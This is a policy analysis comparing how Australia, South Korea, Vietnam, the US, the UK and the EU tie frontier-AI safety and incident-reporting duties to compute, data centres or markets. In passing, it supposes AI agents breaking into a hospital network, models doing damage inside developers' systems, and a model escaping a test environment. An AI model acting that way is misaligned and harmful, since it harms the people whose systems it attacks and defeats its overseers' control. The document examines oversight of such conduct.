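Researchers make a more technical case for regulating AI through the computers it runs on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the inputs to an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and hide, whereas computing power, or compute, comes from physical equipment. Their argument has three premises:

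- **Detectability.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large, power-hungry data centre, which is hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds the chips can stop someone else from using them.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and calculate how much work they can do.

A very small number of companies design and make the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments can use compute to see who is developing advanced AI and to enforce rules on them. In their example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts (MW) before networking, storage and cooling are counted. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had capacity above 100 MW in 2023.

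There is good reason to govern the training of AI models as well as their use. Running a single copy of a trained model takes relatively little computing power, so an authority cannot expect to find every copy. Thieves could also steal a model and run it outside the authority's jurisdiction. A model could do damage inside the developer's own systems before the company had sold any access to it, so a duty that began only at sale would come too late.

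The main counterargument, from the same paper, is that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Most data centres also host ordinary computing, so an authority would need owners to monitor and report what their customers do, which raises privacy concerns. Companies might train a model across many smaller sites, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Some specialised models could be dangerous even with little training compute.

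To get around part of this problem, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes legal obligations for compute providers, the companies that make large-scale computing available for AI, including AI companies that supply their own. Providers would have to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and, in some cases, cut off those who broke the rules. Banks have comparable duties to identify customers and help stop money laundering.

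Providers could probably do much of this with information they already hold. Billing records and basic hardware data can indicate whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. These records cannot show which data went into training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check this, a provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data, or new technology that lets the customer prove its claims without revealing secrets.

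Such records would help with incident reporting. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network from rented servers, the provider's logs could help investigators trace it to a customer, even if the developer had not reported anything. This would work less well where the developer owns the servers, because the company keeping the records would be the one under investigation.

Heim and colleagues' proposal joins compute regulation to AI governance, but it gives little support to a joined regime built on data-centre policy. They expressly focus on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres rather than on the physical sites, and they intend the provider's obligations to complement the developer's. They also warn that AI work may move to countries with weaker oversight unless governments cooperate. Planning approval works in almost the opposite way, because it applies to a single site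 in one country.

### From megawatts to training compute

The argument against using site size as a trigger for safety duties is that these duties should fall on whoever controls a risky model, and a site's power capacity does not show whether it holds such a model or who controls it. A megawatt threshold may still suit power rules.

A calculation shows how much a megawatt figure does reveal. The total training compute that a site could supply is:

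FLOP = (site power ÷ power per chip with overhead) × chip speed × utilisation × seconds

FLOP here means the number of arithmetic operations. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Mills (2026), in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, reported Australian proposals with thresholds at 30 MW and 100 MW, so those are useful sizes to test.

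A 30 MW site could power about 21,400 H100-type chips, at 1.4 kilowatts (kW) each. This figure is based on Sastry and colleagues' 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server, or about 1.28 kW per chip, plus roughly a tenth for other equipment and cooling. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the site would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵ over 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

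Newer chips perform more operations for each unit of electricity. The second row below uses round figures for Nvidia's Blackwell generation: 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 2 kW per chip, including overhead. Everything else stays the same.

| Chip | 30 MW site, 90 days | 100 MW site, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 1.4 kW | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 2 kW | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

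The new chips raise the total compute by more than half without using more power. This matters if a law sets a threshold at a fixed amount of training compute, as California's SB 53 does at 10²⁶ operations. In 90 days, the 30 MW site falls short of that threshold with the older chips and just passes it with the newer ones. The older chips would also pass it if the company trained for about 135 days. Some training methods use less precise numbers, which can roughly double a chip's speed and change the result again.

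A megawatt figure therefore gives only a rough ceiling on training compute, and only for a site full of AI chips used solely for training. Data centres already support other services, such as online banking, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Suppose a bank fills the 30 MW site with ordinary servers that process card payments. The site would put the same load on the grid as the AI company's, so rules about connection costs should apply equally to both. But the bank would have no frontier model whose misbehaviour it could be required to report.

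The Texan developer with customers in Sydney could perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations at a 100 MW site outside Australia, and no Australian site rule would apply, whether the threshold is 30 MW or 1 MW. If it later rented a few servers in Sydney to give customers quicker responses, those servers would still use well under 30 MW.

The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, notes in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that most AI training takes place overseas, largely on computing infrastructure in the United States, where Australian copyright law does not apply. The Commission was discussing copyright, but a safety duty tied to training in Australia would not cover models trained overseas either.

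Supporters of compute regulation can reasonably argue that a threshold could work as a filter even if it doesn't measure risk exactly. The operator of any site above 30 MW would have to declare whether a customer is training a large model there. A bank with such a site would answer "no" and have no further AI duties. This is a sensible use of site size, and it would give the AI regulator a list of places to look. The duty to report incidents would still have to fall on developers, including those that train abroad.

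A joined statute can cover foreign models if it gives the AI rules and the data-centre rules different triggers. The objection about foreign models therefore applies only if the trigger for the AI rules is based on site or training.

### One process for companies

The business case for joining is that one national process would cost companies less than several. *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), a note on the July announcement by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes the framework as a way to streamline approvals that now differ between jurisdictions.

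Most of the saving in paperwork comes from aligning data-centre rules across states. A company planning sites in Victoria and Queensland might prepare one set of energy and water documents instead of two. Adding AI incident reporting to those rules would not reduce its paperwork further, because engineers who model grid demand and those who test AI agents produce different evidence for different reviewers. A data-centre landlord with many customers may also have no information about their AI models to submit.

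*AI 2035*, a paper by Kim, Phillips and colleagues (2026) for the Menzies Research Centre, shows that a government can speed up data-centre approvals without combining data-centre policy with AI governance. It proposes faster approvals for data centres and related energy projects, with full implementation within 12 months, and would use existing regulators, such as those for consumer protection and privacy, for AI transparency. The plan relies on light regulation throughout and has no special reporting duty for frontier AI companies, but a government could speed up approvals in the same way and still pass such a duty in a separate act.

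### One bill for parliament

The political argument for joining is that voters care about power bills and water, so parliament will want to pass a law about them, and safety duties in the same bill will pass too. A separate AI bill might wait years for a place in the legislative programme. The Australian plan combines AI safety with power and water policy in this way, although ministers have not presented it in these terms.

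Safety duties probably do not need to be attached to data-centre policy to be politically viable. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications* (2026) cites a national privacy survey in which only 4% of Australians considered AI companies trustworthy. The figure does not measure support for any particular bill, but it suggests that a politician could propose duties for these companies without much fear of a voter backlash.

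Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, wants the government to halt large-scale data-centre building, and stop fast-tracking sites above 30 MW, until AI safety legislation is in force. Anyone who wants a data centre would then have a reason to support the safety law. The group proposes a formal review after 12 months. If parliament had not passed the law by then, the government would have to extend the freeze or give up its leverage, and investors could wait to see which it chose.

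The main objection to a combined bill is delay. If parliament will not pass the bill until it settles the safety, energy and copyright rules, the safety duties must wait for the slowest dispute. The Straits Times lists disputes over data centres, energy use and copyright among the concerns ministers have raised, and none of these affects how quickly a company should report that its AI agent has broken into a computer.

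Copyright looks like the slowest issue to settle. Priestley told the September hearing that it was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies. The government was considering letting companies train on copyrighted Australian material if they signed financial deals with a substantial number of rights holders, but many creative workers wanted deals with all of them. The Productivity Commission had recommended watching the market for three years before deciding whether to hold a review. If the government followed that advice and kept everything in one bill, safety duties could be delayed until 2029.

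Ministers can prevent this delay by splitting the bill or leaving copyright to a later one. A bill already in preparation may also bring in safety duties sooner than a new one would. Joining the two will therefore not necessarily delay the safety duties, and drafters can avoid the risk fairly easily by keeping those duties in a part that can stand alone. Removing the duties from the bill will take much longer if they depend on definitions from the energy part or on conditions in a training permit.

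### A regulator that wants investors

Supporters of a separate regime argue that a body responsible for attracting investment has a reason to avoid strict enforcement, because it upsets investors. Such a body may investigate slowly, accept weak explanations or ask for small penalties. They conclude that AI governance duties need a regulator with no responsibility for investment.

Australia illustrates the conflict. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses the Office of AI, calls getting the settings right "an economic imperative" and wants Australia to attract investment in AI infrastructure. Suppose a company reports an incident late while it is negotiating a multibillion-dollar training site. An official responsible for both the incident and the negotiations might decide that a private warning was enough. This could happen without corruption, because the site's benefits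 are obvious and the value of a penalty is harder to show.

Electronic Frontiers Australia wants an independent commission that "institutionalises sceptical oversight", with powers to investigate, audit, require incident reports and seek civil penalties. The commission would oversee both AI systems and data-centre infrastructure, but under two separate acts. This is the reverse of the usual proposal, which would combine the laws and keep the regulators separate.

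Australia's plan shows that a joint remit and a conflict of interest are different problems. An inspector who checks both cooling systems and AI models need not favour investors if they have no investment target, while an AI-only regulator could favour them if it sat in a department that ministers judged by how much investment it attracted. The planned Australian regulator would be separate from the Office of AI, which helps, but ministers could still put pressure on it through appointments and funding. Some older industries have had regulators that also promoted them, and those regulators' records are better evidence than speculation about a body that does not exist yet.

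### Using existing law first

The Productivity Commission argues that agencies should first look for gaps in existing law and fill them, leaving AI-specific regulation of either kind as "a last resort". It says many harms involving AI are already illegal, or could become so through small amendments. It also argues that a law that applies to any technology will stay relevant longer than one written for AI, and will not leave a loophole for someone who causes the same harm by other means. New AI rules, by contrast, create uncertainty until courts have interpreted them.

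The Commission cites a 2024 act on sexual deepfakes as a good example of filling a gap in the law. AI had made it cheap to produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament made it a crime to share such images without consent, whether or not they were made with AI. The Commission also praises the medicines regulator for checking its own legislation, finding most of it suitable for AI and identifying definitions that might need amendment, such as "manufacturer".

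Its interim report in August 2025 had recommended pausing all work on mandatory guardrails, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). The final report objected that the proposed guardrails took too little account of existing regulation and regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, instead of outcomes. It also objected to the proposal's suggestion that general-purpose AI above an unspecified technical threshold be treated as inherently high-risk, which could include common tools such as ChatGPT.

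The Commission also considered copying other countries, because Australia imports much of its AI technology, but found no consensus among them. Jurisdictions with no AI-specific law accounted for 49% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Those with broad AI laws accounted for 35%, and those with narrow ones for 16%.

Critics mainly dispute the order of work. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI 2025) called for a "proactive regulatory response" so that people share in AI's benefits and the law deals with its harms. It wanted existing laws reformed alongside the guardrails. The Commission replied that if the guardrails were designed before the gap analyses, it would be unclear how they would fit with other rules. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that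 applying existing laws to them is "extremely difficult" without an overarching act.

Incident reporting raises a further difficulty for the Commission, because an agency looking for gaps needs to know what is going wrong, and a reporting duty would help it find out. In a submission to the Department of Home Affairs about the minister's powers to direct critical infrastructure operators, Good Ancestors argued that the minister could not use an existing power to restrict risky vendors without information the government did not have. It therefore recommended requiring transparency from AI developers and setting up an incident reporting mechanism. On this view, the government needs a reporting duty before it can use existing law properly.

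The Commission's own reasoning leaves room for a reporting duty on any company that offers a frontier model in Australia. The Commission accepts technology-specific rules where general ones are inadequate, and gives the example of car models, which must meet Australian Design Rules before anyone can import them. Those rules apply to a car made in Japan because someone wants to bring it into Australia, regardless of where the factory is or how much electricity it uses. The reporting duty would similarly apply because a company offers its model in Australia.

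### Obligations spread across several laws

Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, criticises filling gaps one at a time, noting that Australian companies face a series of obligations on different timetables, from December's privacy rule on automated decisions to the national standards. Neely warns that a piecemeal regime "never feels urgent". Each measure looks narrow, so a company's directors may underestimate the total.

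The argument supports a single AI act, and the worry behind it is reasonable for a company that uses AI in hiring, customer service and lending. It is weaker for frontier AI companies, which employ lawyers to follow these changes and would have most of their new safety duties in one place under the November plan. Separate timetables also allow the December privacy rule to start on time even if ministers and musicians are still arguing about copyright.

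According to Neely, the September consultation paper already included incident reporting among the safety conditions for frontier AI training. That version made training the trigger, so a company that trained in Australia would have had to report incidents, while a competitor selling an equally capable model from overseas would not.

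## Legal texts compared: AI duties tied to infrastructure or industry policy

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, already covers both parts of what Australia is planning. It includes an article on data centres and sets safety duties for the most powerful AI systems. Those duties do not depend on a system being trained in Korea, so a developer cannot avoid them by building its data centre abroad. The Act's weak points are the deadline for reporting incidents, which was still in draft in August 2026, and the size of the fines.

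### One Korean act for industry and safety

Article 1 of South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, in CSET's English translation, gives the act's aims as protecting human rights and dignity and "strengthening national competitiveness". The rest of the act also covers both aims. In the official article list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 25, on policy measures for AI data centres, appears among articles on start-ups, AI professionals and industrial clusters. Article 32, on AI safety, is in the next chapter, on ethics and trustworthiness. Article 25 concerns what the government should do for data centres, and running a data centre does not by itself make an operator subject to the safety duties in Article 32.

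*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes the combination to "logrolling", in which groups with different aims trade support. Officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT, which steered the bill, informally implied that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI. They included regulation to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. Park advised the ministry against following the European Union's model and later chaired a subcommittee that drafted amendments, so the account is not neutral. But it fits the act, which has more provisions on promotion than on regulation.

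In Korea, the safety duties helped the industrial policy pass parliament, which is nearly the reverse of the political argument for a single Australian bill.

The combined act was slow to pass. A parliamentary subcommittee approved a consolidated bill in February 2023, but civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to the ministry's proposed principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. That bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary session. The next parliament removed the principle and passed the act on 26 December 2024. An argument about industrial policy therefore helped delay the safety duties by almost two years. Critics of a combined Australian bill worry about this kind of delay, but this is only one case, and a separate safety bill might also have met opposition.

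### Who owes the Korean safety duties

Article 32 requires an AI business to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The business must also set up a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and submit the results of all this work to the science minister. A presidential decree limits the article to systems that meet three tests together:

- training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total;
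- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could broadly and seriously affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

California's SB 53 uses the same compute figure. A company can calculate its training compute, at least roughly. The other two tests need judgement, so a company that wanted to stay outside the law could dispute either.

When Park was writing, no Korean model had reached the threshold, and projections put only a few American models above it, including recent versions of GPT and Grok. Korea's frontier duties therefore applied at first to foreign companies, which may help explain why domestic industry objected more to other parts of the act.

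The act can reach those companies because it applies to conduct that affects the Korean market, wherever their buildings are. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that the draft decree gave this rule legal force. A foreign AI business must also appoint a representative in Korea if it meets any of four conditions: total annual turnover of 1 trillion won, AI turnover of 10 billion won, an average of a million Korean users in the last quarter of the year, or a previous fine under the act. The Texan developer with customers in Sydney would have to appoint one if it had a million users in Seoul, even with no servers there.

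It is less clear who owes the duties when one company modifies another's model. The ministry's draft notice on Article 32 covers the developer of a system above the threshold and any business whose "substantial modification" takes a system over it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a hospital software company fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own material) with another 6 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.01 × 10²⁶. If the system also meets the other two tests, the software company could owe the full set of duties after supplying about 6% of the compute, while the original developer owes none.

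This example follows an objection from BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. It points out that the company fine-tuning a model may know little about the original training data or test results. It wants the ministry to define "substantial modification" and limit that company's duties to the risks its own changes create. That seems right, although the original developer would still have no duties for a model that someone else had pushed over the threshold. The draft also lets companies leave out of the total any computing that did not substantially improve performance, without defining "substantially", so the total is open to dispute.

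### A 24-hour deadline that was still in draft

Article 32 leaves the methods of compliance to a ministerial notice, which is binding but easier to change than an act. The article itself sets no deadline for reporting an incident. The ministry also released safety guidelines on the day the act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, but such guidelines are not binding.

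The deadline changed a good deal between drafts. In September 2025 the draft notice gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. The draft on which BSA commented in August 2026 had three stages:

1. within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, report that it has happened;
2. within seven days of that report, describe the initial response;
3. within 15 days of that report, explain how the company dealt with the incident.

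A company that learned of an incident at 9 am on 1 March and reported it at 9 am on 2 March would have to submit its second report by 9 March and its final report by 17 March. The final report must cover the cause, the scale of the damage, the removal of remaining risks and a plan to prevent a repeat.

The draft's text sets out four of the five elements of an enforceable duty fairly well: a responsible business, an event, a deadline and an authority. The event is the least clear of the four. The draft defines a safety incident as a failure or similar event in which a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights becomes real, or in which public safety suffers serious harm. BSA observes that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, property and choice of occupation. A company might therefore have to decide within a day whether a chatbot's false statement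 about someone was an incident.

The association also finds it unclear when the reporting period starts, and Australia's planned duty has the same gap. BSA wants the duty to begin when the company confirms an incident, but a company could then delay its report by investigating slowly. A better starting point would be when the company reasonably believes an incident has happened, because a regulator could compare the company's internal records with the time of the report.

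BSA has a stronger case on the last report, because fifteen days may be too short to find the cause of a failure in a large model and quantify the damage. But BSA's alternative, a report "as soon as practicable", would remove the fixed deadline and leave the ministry with much the same problem as Australia's "rapidly". A second extension with a fixed end date would allow more time to investigate and keep compliance easy to check.

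BSA asked the ministry to hold back the notice until an expert group had finished reviewing the act. The ministry had launched the group in March 2026, two months after the act came into force. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that by September the group had begun drafting amendments from its proposals and was also looking at AI agents and at AI in robots and other physical machines. Companies therefore faced a new reporting rule while the act behind it might be rewritten.

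Members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills of their own between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would require businesses to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance. Others concern training data and the labels on AI-generated content. The act is broad enough that parliament can conveniently put all of these in it, but frontier developers therefore have to follow a law that keeps changing for reasons unrelated to them.

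### A fine of 30 million won

The maximum administrative fine under the Korean act is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for any frontier developer. It equals 0.003% of annual turnover for a company with turnover of 1 trillion won, the level at which a foreign business must appoint a representative.

A missed report might not lead immediately to a fine either. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, violating corrective orders and refusing inspections among the grounds for a fine. If a company breached the safety duties, the ministry would probably have to order it to comply first, and could fine it only if it refused. The order may matter more than the fine, because the ministry can also tell a company to suspend what it is doing, and losing access to Korean customers would cost far more than $20,000.

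The ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency. A company that did not report a model's escape from a test environment would probably face neither an investigation nor a fine in 2026 if nobody was hurt. Korea's AI safety statute is in force, but until the notice is final and the grace period ends, its incident reporting duty will be little more enforceable than the one Australia has announced.

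### Korea gives data centres a law of their own

On 7 May 2026 the Korean parliament passed a separate act to promote AI data centres. The act will take effect in February 2027. Shin & Kim's *Special Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Industry* (2026) explains that power shortages and complicated permits had held back investment. Developers will be able to send the science minister one combined application for permits that several agencies now handle.

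If one of those agencies does not refuse a permit within the legal review period, the act treats the permit as granted the next day. The period is 150 days for an assessment of the effect on the power grid and 90 days for consultation on an energy-use plan. Data centres outside the Seoul area will not need the grid assessment. Parliament refused one request, to allow direct contracts with gas-fired power plants, because of concerns about the national grid.

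Within 18 months of passing the AI Basic Act, which covered both AI governance and data centres, Korea moved most of its data-centre policy into a new statute. That statute still defines an AI data centre by reference to Article 25 of the AI Basic Act, adding standards for equipment and size. Amending Article 25 could therefore change who qualifies for faster permits, but not who owes safety duties, because Article 32 has its own trigger.

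The two laws also share a regulator. The science ministry will take the permit applications and already receives the safety results under Article 32. Korea has separate statutes with separate triggers, but it has given both jobs to a ministry that wants investment.

In Park's example of what can follow, the ministry was worried about burdening industry and used its guidelines to exclude most companies that deploy AI from the duties for high-impact systems, such as hiring software. It treated these companies as "users" whom the law protects. When a company uses another developer's AI tool to reject a job applicant, the developer therefore owes most of its duties to the company, not the applicant. The ministry did this by interpreting the act, without asking parliament to amend it.

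The same thing has not clearly happened to the frontier duties. Park finds that the ministry changed little there because so few companies were affected. Between the two drafts, the ministry shortened the deadline for a first incident report from seven days to 24 hours. The long grace period, however, suggests leniency. On this evidence, a ministry that promotes AI may write demanding rules for a handful of foreign developers and still be reluctant to enforce them.

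### Vietnam moves AI out of its industry law

Vietnam made a similar separation faster. In June 2025 the National Assembly passed a Law on Digital Technology Industry, which included a chapter on AI and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. On 10 December 2025 it passed a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence, effective from 1 March 2026. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that 429 of the 434 deputies voted for it.

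Article 33 of the AI law repeals all of Chapter IV of the industry law and four provisions elsewhere in it, according to the translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from VGP, the government's news portal. The rest of the industry law remains. The repeal took effect on 1 March, so the old AI provisions were in force for two months.

According to the official explanation in Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025), Vietnam urgently needed to put resolutions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, into law and to establish "a specialised legal framework" for a field with wide effects. In *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025), Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology spoke of balancing risk control and innovation. The official reasons do not include any failure of the joint law.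 The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia writes in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that the AI law takes many of its concepts from the European Union's AI Act.

Vietnam's deputies voted to replace the AI chapter of an industry law three weeks before it came into force, so they had no experience of enforcing it. The vote shows that the country's leaders thought AI needed more than a chapter in an industry law, but not that the chapter had worked badly.

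The new law also combines AI rules with infrastructure and industry policy more than its title suggests. It has a chapter on national AI infrastructure, a development fund and incentives for clusters of AI companies. Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure, once the prime minister has listed them. The same act regulates how AI behaves. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on the whole field, including developing the infrastructure and handling violations.

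Vietnam kept the law's scope separate from infrastructure policy. The law applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, with no threshold for compute or electricity. The Texan developer would probably be covered if it sold access in Hanoi. If its system counted as high-risk, the developer would also need a legal contact point in the country.

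Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and to notify the authorities at the same time. Users and businesses that deploy the system must also record the incident and promptly report it. The reports go through a single national portal, which avoids the uncertainty in Australia over where to send a notice.

The definition of a serious incident is broad, including events that only risk causing significant harm as well as those that cause it, and listing cybersecurity and public order alongside life and health. A failed break-in could therefore count. But the event must occur "during the operation of an artificial intelligence system", and a developer might argue that a model still in training or internal testing is not yet in operation. That reading could exclude some of a frontier developer's most informative failures.

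The duty also falls on several parties at once. If an AI tool in a clinic gives dangerous dosing advice, the model's developer, the company selling the tool, the clinic and the doctor using it could each have to report it. This makes it harder for any of them to stay silent, since a report from one would expose the others' failure to report, but each could also assume that another has already reported it.

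Vietnam's act specifies who must report, which events and through what channel, but it gives no figure for the deadline or the penalty. Its only time limit is "promptly", and the government is to set the detailed reporting rules, so whether a five-day delay is lawful depends on those rules. Article 29 allows administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution, and also leaves the administrative details to the government. Systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance.

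### American conditions that disappeared in 2025

The United States tried to attach AI duties directly to data centres. In Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, President Biden directed the defence and energy departments to find federal land that companies could lease for large AI data centres. Companies that leased the land would have to bring clean power, meet security standards and agree to have models developed at the site evaluated for national-security risks. Australian officials described a similar bargain in September 2026, in which companies would get copyright certainty instead of federal land.

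The order's duties applied only to companies that leased sites under it. A company that built on private land in Texas had no duties under the order, however powerful its models were. Because companies could decline the sites, the order would have applied to those most willing to accept its terms.

A second measure, the Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, was published the next day and would have required licences to send advanced AI chips to most of the world. Companies could have avoided individual licences by qualifying as approved data-centre operators, which meant accepting conditions on security, reporting and where they placed their computing power. The rule would also have controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The reports it required were meant to help the government track chips and did not cover AI incidents.

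On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's data-centre order on 23 July 2025 in a new order that sped up federal permits for data centres.

Joining AI duties to data-centre policy may not be what makes them fragile. Trump had already revoked Biden's broader AI order of 2023, which was mainly about AI governance, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results, but it also required companies to declare large computing clusters, so it is not a pure example of a separate regime. All three measures came from the executive branch, so the next administration could withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

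State statutes have been harder to remove. Park notes that in December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and sought a federal framework that would override them. He could not revoke California's SB 53 by order, as he had revoked Biden's orders. Legal form therefore better explains the 2025 withdrawals, which provide little evidence about whether a statute combining AI duties with infrastructure or industry policy would be fragile.

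The July order, however, shows a risk of joining AI duties to data-centre policy. The new administration wanted data centres as much as the old one did, and it kept the federal support but dropped the evaluation of models. Attaching the safety condition to a popular building programme did not protect the condition. A statute would have made it slower to remove, but a parliament that wanted only the investment could still have amended the law.

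The United States has since returned to controlling computing power, with a November 2026 rule that requires a licence for remote use of advanced chips. The rule applies to access to the hardware, so a customer abroad can fall under such a rule without owning a chip or a data centre. Licensing controls who may use computing power, but a government still needs another way to detect when a model has misbehaved.

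### British growth zones without an AI act

The United Kingdom supports data centres without attaching AI governance duties to them. In January 2025 it announced AI Growth Zones, areas where developers can expect faster planning decisions and help with power connections. Building in a zone does not oblige a company to test its models or report their failures.

Britain has no separate AI statute either. In its 2023 white paper, which Park quotes, the government wrote, "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." Existing regulators would deal with AI according to its use, so the medicines regulator would handle a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator a lending model. A new government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but by late 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The government's AI Security Institute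 tests frontier models by agreement with the companies.

Keeping AI duties out of infrastructure policy is sensible if a separate law follows, but Britain shows the risk that it won't. The growth zones went ahead because investors and local politicians wanted them, while no comparable group wanted a reporting duty. An Australian minister could use this to argue for putting AI duties and infrastructure policy in one bill. The obvious counterargument is Korea's 2023 bill, which lapsed, and neither country's experience settles the question.

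The table compares the instruments. For Korea it uses the reporting deadlines in the draft of August 2026.

| Country | Statute | Regulator | Trigger | Reporting duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026; separate data-centre act from February 2027 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, advanced technology and serious risk | Draft: 24 hours from awareness, with further reports 7 and 15 days later | Up to 30 million won; mostly deferred in 2026 |
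| Vietnam | AI law, in force March 2026; replaced a chapter of the industry law | Ministry of Science and Technology | Taking part in AI activities in Vietnam | Serious incidents, "promptly" | Administrative or criminal; details left to the government |
| United States: federal sites | None; executive order, revoked July 2025 | Defence and energy departments, as landlords | Leasing federal land for an AI data centre | Model evaluation and security conditions | Terms of the lease |
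| United States: chips | Export rules: diffusion rule, withdrawn 2025; remote-use rule, November 2026 | Commerce Department | Exporting advanced chips or using them remotely | Licence conditions | Export-control penalties |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute; planning and power support for growth zones | No dedicated AI regulator | None for AI duties | None specific to AI models | None specific to AI models |

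## Legal texts compared: AI duties in their own law

The European Union, California and New York each have an act that imposes AI governance duties and leaves data-centre policy almost entirely to other laws. In none of the three does a building trigger the duties. All three acts name an authority to receive incident reports and set penalties well above Korea's. But a model can do a lot of damage without causing an incident that its developer clearly has to report. New York's act also does not take effect until January 2027.

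### Europe's duty on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for frontier developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and Korea. The European Commission can also designate other models. The duties apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of where it trained the model, so the Texan developer would have them if it sold access in Paris, even with no servers in Europe.

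Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The article does not set a deadline in days.

The same article requires developers to protect both the model and the "physical infrastructure of the model". A developer that rents servers in someone else's data centre is responsible for adequate security there, presumably through its contract with the owner, who has no duties under the article. A law with a market trigger can therefore still govern security in a data centre by putting the duty on the company that controls the model.

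### Deadlines in a voluntary code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the missing deadlines. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, agree to send a first report within:

- two days, if their model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
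- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters;
- 10 days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Companies therefore cannot wait until they have confirmed the cause, an option BSA wanted in Korea.

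Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. Its first report is due by 6 March and must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as it knows them. If it sends that report on the last day, it must send an update by 3 April and at least every four weeks after that until it resolves the incident. If it resolves the incident on 10 April, the final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is due by 9 June.

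This timetable deals fairly well with BSA's complaint that 15 days is too short to explain a failure in a large model. The company has time to investigate, and the AI Office still hears about the incident in the first week. One weakness is that the company largely controls when the 60 days for the final report begin, because they run from when the incident is "resolved", meaning the company has adopted corrective measures. The four-weekly updates limit how much it can gain by waiting.

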